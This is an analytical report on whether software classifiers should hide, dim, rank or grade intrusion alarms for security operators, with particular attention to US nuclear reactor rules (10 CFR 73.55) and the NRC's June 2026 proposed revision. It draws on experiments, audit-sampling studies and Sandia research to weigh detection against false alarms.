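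The system can show the operator a running count of the alarms it has hidden in each zone. At this site, it hides an average of eight an hour across all zones. If hidden alarms arrive at random, 20 or more in an hour would happen about once in 4,000 hours, so such a burst probably means bad weather, a fault or someone setting off alarms on purpose. The count can also reveal a dead sensor. With 20 zones, each would average about ten hidden alarms a day, so a day with none would be very unlikely unless something had broken. But the count would not reveal a careful intruder who set off only one extra alarm.

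Dimming keeps each item in place on the screen but makes it fainter. St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, tested this with 27 experienced US Navy personnel in a realistic simulation of air defence. Participants monitored a crowded airspace and had to respond to aircraft that posed a serious threat. An algorithm continually rated every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Compared with an ordinary display, dimming made responses to threatening aircraft 25 per cent timelier, and it helped most with threats away from the centre of the display. It had very little effect on which aircraft participants judged threatening. Of the 27 participants, 25 preferred it.

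The participants spot-checked the algorithm's ratings, which St. John and colleagues considered appropriate. This is the best evidence for any of the intermediate designs, because the users were professionals and they continued to monitor items the software had rated low. A map of the perimeter with faint marks for low-scoring alarms could also let an operator see a trail leading inwards, which a list sorted by score would break up.

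The result may not hold for operators on a night shift, however. The naval task included real threats to find, whereas an alarm station operator might spot-check dimmed alarms for years without finding an intruder, and would have good reason to stop checking. For a guarded site, the most important figure is how often people notice a threat that the algorithm has wrongly dimmed. A few failures to notice could easily be missed in an overall result.

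In random promotion, the system picks a small random share of the hidden alarms and immediately shows them to the operator as ordinary alarms, without marking them as promoted. The operator assesses them like any others, so the method doesn't depend on the operator being curious about what was hidden. It gives the operator a chance to stop an intruder, which an audit the next morning does not. It also supplies unbiased examples for retraining.

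In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) work out which cases a classifier should pass to a person whose accuracy falls as the workload rises. They show that it is best to refer the cases where the expected cost of leaving the decision to the machine exceeds that of a human decision by the most. In an experiment with a simulated radar screen, this rule did significantly better than one that took no account of the individual case. Under such a rule, an alarm that the classifier considers almost certainly harmless would normally stay with the machine. But the calculation relies on the classifier's own probability. If that probability is badly wrong for one kind of intruder, the rule will keep withholding the alarms that intruder sets off without anyone finding out.

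The US Internal Revenue Service also has to choose between using what it knows and checking what it doesn't. It audits some tax returns because they look suspicious and others at random, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) simulated different mixtures on real audit data from 2006 to 2014, with 600 audits a year. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4 per cent. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced this error to 6.1 per cent and recovered $41.3 million. The difference in revenue could be due to chance.

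Henderson and colleagues also tested a method that gives suspicious returns a higher chance of selection but gives every return some chance. Each result is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a return with a 2 per cent chance counts as 50 returns. The method recovered $41.5 million with an average error of only 0.4 per cent, although single estimates varied widely. A site could use the same method to promote one in ten of the alarms just below the hiding threshold and one in 100 of those at the bottom, so that it sees more of the doubtful alarms but still samples the rest.

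The comparison with tax makes random promotion look more productive than it would be. Almost half of the returns that the IRS simulation picked at random led to a correction of at least $200, while an operator could assess promoted alarms for an entire career and never see an intruder. They would occasionally see a contractor or a spoiled picture that the filter should not have hidden. Promoting one alarm in 20 is also weak protection, since an intruder who has learned to score low and sets off a single alarm would still get past the filter 19 times out of 20. If the intruder set off three alarms that the filter would otherwise hide, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one was promoted, and the operator would still have to recognize what was on the video.

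## What nuclear sites use and what the rules require

Federal regulation limits which of the three designs a US power reactor can use. Under the current rule, every alarm must appear in two staffed alarm stations, and the site must assess each one. This rules out most forms of hiding once the system has declared an alarm, but some software filters sensor data before that point. In June 2026, the NRC proposed a looser rule that would no longer explicitly require a site to assess every alarm.

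### Sandia's alarm-station designs

*Central alarm station interface for situation awareness* (Speed, 2021), a Sandia patent, describes a way of judging alarms together instead of one at a time. The interface displays the alarms, and pattern-recognition algorithms look for relationships between their locations and times. If the algorithms find a pattern, the system identifies the alarms as genuine. An alarm at the outer fence followed by one at the inner fence and one at a door might form such a pattern. The alarms appear on the screen whether or not they form a pattern, so this is closest to grading with two grades.

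A pattern of alarms means less when harmless alarms are more frequent. Suppose the imaginary site with 200 alarms a day is divided into 20 zones, and a pattern is an alarm followed within five minutes by one in any of three neighbouring zones, and then by another in the same way. If harmless alarms occur independently, about 1 per cent of them will start such a sequence by chance, or two a day. In a storm with 2,000 alarms a day, about 42 per cent will do so, or more than 800 a day. Wind also tends to shake neighbouring stretches of fence together, which would add to the accidental patterns. A stricter definition, such as steady movement inwards, would exclude many of them. But an intruder who sets off only one sensor forms no pattern, so an operator should not take the lack of one as a sign that an alarm is harmless.

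A patent does not have to show how well an invention works, and this one is not evidence that the interface reduces missed intrusions or that any site uses it.

Sandia has also interviewed expert alarm-station operators to find out what they need. The interviews, described in the 2019 technical report *Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements*, used goal-directed task analysis, which starts with an operator's goals, works out the decisions each goal requires, and then lists the information needed for each decision. For example, to find the cause of an alarm, an operator must decide whether a person is present, and needs video from just before the alarm to do so. Sandia used the results to improve the interface of its Portable Intrusion Detection System, but customers' requirements and differences between settings limited which recommendations it could adopt.

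Quicker access to the right video would help whether alarms are hidden, ranked or graded, so this work doesn't favour any of the three. It would particularly help an operator recognize an intruder in a low-scoring alarm. However, interviews can establish what information experienced operators want, but not whether having it makes them miss fewer intruders.

Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics acts earlier, combining data from several sensors before it raises an alarm. For the operator, this is a form of hiding, because movement that the software discards never appears on the screen.

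How a system combines its sensors determines what it discards. Suppose two sensors each respond to 90 per cent of intruders and 10 per cent of harmless disturbances, and err independently. A system that requires both to respond detects 81 per cent of intruders and raises an alarm for only 1 per cent of harmless disturbances. One that requires either to respond detects 99 per cent of intruders but raises an alarm for 19 per cent of harmless disturbances. A system that weighs the strength of both signals can balance detection against false alarms better than either rule, for the same reason that a full score is more useful than a yes-or-no cue.

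Little public information exists about what nuclear sites use. The accounts of Argus at Y-12 mention no classifier that sorted alarms for the operators, and Sandia's temporal classifier was still in development in 2018.

### The current rule for power reactors

The US regulation *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.55) requires reactor companies to be able to detect, assess, intercept and stop attackers at all times. This applies to attackers up to the "design basis threat", the adversary that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a site to be able to defeat. The rule does not apply to Y-12, which belongs to the US Department of Energy.

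When a sensor raises an alarm, the equipment must annunciate it (announce it by light and sound) in at least two alarm stations on the site. Both stations must have an operator on duty at all times and must show the video simultaneously. The alarm must indicate its type and location. For the perimeter, operators must have live video and a recording from before and after each alarm.

The company must then "assess and initiate response to all alarms" in accordance with its security plans. It must also record every alarm with its cause and outcome, and operators in both stations must know each outcome.

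Ranking and grading can meet the display requirements, as long as every alarm sounds and appears immediately. The company must still assess every alarm, whatever its rank or grade. A site that regularly left low-ranked alarms unopened would break the rule, even if the classifier had ranked them correctly. The rule requires the system to support a timely response but sets no time limit in minutes.

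Two stations make it easier to assess every alarm. The model by Bandlow and colleagues uses 45 seconds an alarm, and at that rate two operators who divided the work could in theory assess 3,840 a day. But the rule doesn't require them to divide it, and a site might prefer the second operator to check the first one's decisions.

The duty to record causes also provides labelled data for a classifier. A reactor with 200 alarms a day would collect 73,000 examples a year, including the low-scoring alarms that a site with a filter might never examine. An alarm would be mislabelled if its cause was assessed wrongly.

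### Whether hiding an alarm could count as assessing it

A company that wanted to hide alarms could argue that its classifier assesses them. The rule makes the licensee, the company that holds the reactor's licence, responsible for assessment without specifying who must do it. It also requires the licensee to judge threats by "pre-established assessment methodologies and procedures", which could include a classifier with a fixed threshold. If the classifier recognized a fox, it would also supply the cause that the log requires. The rule does not mention classifiers, so it neither explicitly permits nor explicitly forbids this.

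Other parts of the rule suggest that a person should assess alarms. Operators must not have other duties that would interfere with detecting and assessing alarms, and the system must provide a visual display that someone can use to assess them. A score alone would be a poor log entry, because "94 per cent likely to be harmless" does not give the alarm's cause.

Even if a classifier's decision does count as assessment, the argument doesn't justify hiding alarms. Annunciation is a separate requirement, so the alarm would still have to sound and appear in both stations. On this reading, a classifier might be allowed to close an alarm once it had appeared, but not to keep it off the screen. Closing it automatically would save the operator the time needed to check it, but the alarm would still interrupt their work. Silently listing suppressed alarms would not be enough either, because the alarm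 has to be audible.

Under the rule, the NRC may authorize an alternative measure if the company shows that it meets the same general objectives and protects the site at least as well as the requirement it replaces. The company has to submit a technical basis and get approval before it makes the change.

The obvious technical basis for hiding alarms would be a test that compares joint misses when operators face staged intrusions with and without the filter. The test would have to be large. In the estimates based on the chemical plant experiments, people missed about seven events in 30 with a strict binary system and ten in 30 with four stages. A site would need roughly 300 staged intrusions with each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual level of statistical significance.

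### Filtering before or after the alarm

Every alarm system ignores some of what its sensors pick up. When a breeze moves a fence too weakly to pass the sensor's threshold, nobody expects the operator to assess the movement or the company to log it. A fused system like Deliberate Motion Analytics extends this principle, because it raises an alarm only after its software has combined the sensors' readings.

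So the same classifier could have a different legal status depending on whether the company says it is part of the detector. If the sensor declares an alarm and a separate classifier withholds it, the site has failed to annunciate an alarm. If the classifier is part of the detector and rejects a signal, no alarm has been declared, so the site has nothing to annunciate, assess or record. In the example of 68 alarms, a company that put its filter inside the detector could report that it had 34 alarms and assessed them all, although the operator would still miss the six intruders among the other 34.

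The company remains responsible for the classifier's errors wherever the classifier is placed. If the classifier misses an intrusion, that is a failure of detection, and the rule requires perimeter equipment that can detect an attempt to get through the barrier before it succeeds. The company must also test how well its detection equipment performs. If a sensor responds to 95 per cent of staged intrusions and the classifier passes on 23 of every 29 of those, as in the example, the two together detect only about 75 per cent. To keep the combined rate at 90 per cent, the classifier would have to pass on about 95 per cent of the intrusions that the sensor picked up.

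These percentages are illustrative, but they show how a company should test an early filter. The company has to stage the intrusion in front of the complete system, with the classifier switched on, and record whether an alarm reaches the operator. A test that checks only the sensor would miss the errors the classifier introduces.

The rule already requires companies to test each intrusion alarm at least once every seven days. A site with 20 alarms would run more than 1,000 tests a year. Running these tests through the classifier would quickly reveal if it had stopped passing on alarms altogether. But if a guard triggers the sensor in the same way each week, 1,000 successes mostly show that the classifier recognizes that one movement, so an audit of the filter would still need varied staged intrusions.

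The distinction between early and late filtering matters less under international guidance. The IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, define detection as a process that begins when a system senses a possible malicious act and ends with an assessment of the alarm's cause. Filtering is therefore part of detection whether it happens before or after the alarm, and a company should count the filter's misses either way. The IAEA also recommends a permanently staffed central alarm station to monitor and assess alarms. Its recommendations are addressed to governments, which decide how to put them into national rules.

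Filtering early still has a practical advantage when the software has several sensors. A classifier that only reviews alarms one sensor has already raised can remove nuisance alarms, but it cannot detect an intruder whom that sensor missed. A detector that combines data from several sensors can do both, provided that its designers use some of the improvement to detect more intruders and not all of it to reduce alarms.

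An early filter should also save the readings and video for the events it discards. The rule wouldn't require these records for events that never became alarms, but nobody could audit the filter without them.

Two further requirements affect a classifier wherever it is placed. The system must indicate automatically when one of its components fails, so a classifier that loses its video should report the loss rather than return a low score. An operator must not be able to change the status of a detection point unless the operator in the other station knows and agrees. Raising a zone's hiding threshold partly switches off its sensors, so the same safeguard would make sense for threshold changes, including those that software makes automatically on a busy night.

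### NRC's June 2026 proposal

The NRC (2026) proposal would replace many detailed instructions in section 73.55 with statements of what a site's security must achieve. It responds to a May 2025 executive order that required the commission to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor companies.

The proposal is not yet law, according to the latest schedule available. The order called for final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. But Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker based on the commission's own plans, lists 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the security rule as of 1 September. NRC describes its rulemaking dates as staff estimates, so this one could move again. The final text could also differ from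 the proposal.

The table compares the two versions of section 73.55 on the points that matter most to an alarm station.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm stations | At least two, always staffed, with alarms and video in both at once | The same |
| Form of an alarm | Light and sound, with type and location | Must annunciate, but the form is open |
| Assessment | Ability to assess at all times, and a duty to assess all alarms | Ability to assess at all times |
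| Log of each alarm, its cause and outcome | Required | No longer in this section |
| Operators' knowledge | Both stations know the outcome of all alarms | The same |
| Perimeter video | Live and recorded, from before and after each alarm | The same |
| Security reviews | At least every 24 months | As often as their importance to safety warrants |

The proposal would help ranking and grading more than hiding. Sites would no longer have an explicit duty to assess every alarm, so a company could argue that its operators may leave the lowest-ranked alarms unopened during a storm, or clear the lowest-graded ones without watching the video. The company would have to show that the site could still detect and assess intruders at all times.

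Hiding alarms would still be hard to justify under the new wording, because detection equipment would still have to annunciate in both stations and operators would still have to know what became of every alarm. But the new wording would not require sound, so a silent entry in a separate list might count as annunciation. The reactor operators in the control-room study had lists like this for their low-priority alarms. A company could come close to hiding alarms by sending low-scoring ones to a list that its operators seldom opened.

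One proposed change would make alarm assessment depend more on a site's own documents. At present, a company that receives an alarm must first determine whether there is a threat and how serious it is. The proposed text would require only that the company carry out its safeguards contingency plan, which sets out how it responds to threats. Since no site could treat every alarm caused by an animal as an attack, the plan would have to set out how operators assess alarms. The plan could then give a classifier a role without any change to the rule.

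Removing the log requirement from section 73.55 would not necessarily end record-keeping, because section 73.70 separately covers security records. But section 73.55 currently requires a cause to be recorded for every alarm, which is unusually useful for checking a classifier. A site with a classifier should keep recording causes even if no rule requires it.

The NRC argues that the essential functions would not change, because companies would still have to detect, assess, intercept and stop attackers. Its clearest argument about technology concerns lighting. The current rule requires at least 0.2 foot-candles in certain outdoor areas unless the site uses low-light technology, and the commission says modern equipment can detect more at longer range than a person can in that light. This is a good reason not to prescribe lamps, but it has little bearing on whether software should decide which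 alarms a person sees. The proposed wording for alarm stations does not mention classifiers.

*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, says the changes would let owners greatly weaken their defences against terrorists and that the real aim is to save owners money. The commission expects the industry to save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, but that estimate covers the whole proposal, including changes to drug testing and security clearances, so it doesn't show how much a company would save by assessing fewer alarms.

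### Judging a classifier by performance

A duty to assess every alarm is easy to inspect, because an inspector can compare the list of alarms with the list of assessments and look for gaps. But if an operator clears an alarm without looking at the video, the alarm is still recorded as assessed, so a site's records can show full compliance even when it has missed an intruder.

A performance-based rule could address this by letting a company defend a filter by arguing that its operators caught more intruders with it. Under the same rule, a regulator could reject a design that showed every alarm but left operators too busy to look at them properly. Either judgement would require good evidence, and nearly all of it would have to come from staged intrusions.

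The proposal would leave fewer opportunities to collect such evidence. It would cut tactical response drills from four a year to two, and members of each shift would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. Each site would still hold at least one such exercise a year. The NRC considers this sufficient because sites have mature training programmes and other ways of evaluating their guards. These drills mainly test the armed response, but they also realistically test what reaches the alarm station and how the operator responds. A company that wanted to rely on a classifier would need to add its own tests.

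How closely the commission examined those tests would depend on whether the reactor was new. For a new reactor, it would review the security plan before approving it. Existing reactors could keep their present arrangements, and if they changed them to use the new flexibility, the commission would generally check the results through inspections. An inspector would need the discarded alarms and their video to judge a filter already in use, so the site has another reason to keep them.

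Under the proposal, some future reactors might be exempt from the requirements for alarm stations. If a company could show, without relying on detection, assessment, operators' actions or armed guards, that no attack within the design basis threat could cause a radiation release above set limits, the rest of section 73.55, including those requirements, would not apply. A company that relied on detection and assessment would still have to meet the requirements for them and show that its alarm system would work during an attack.
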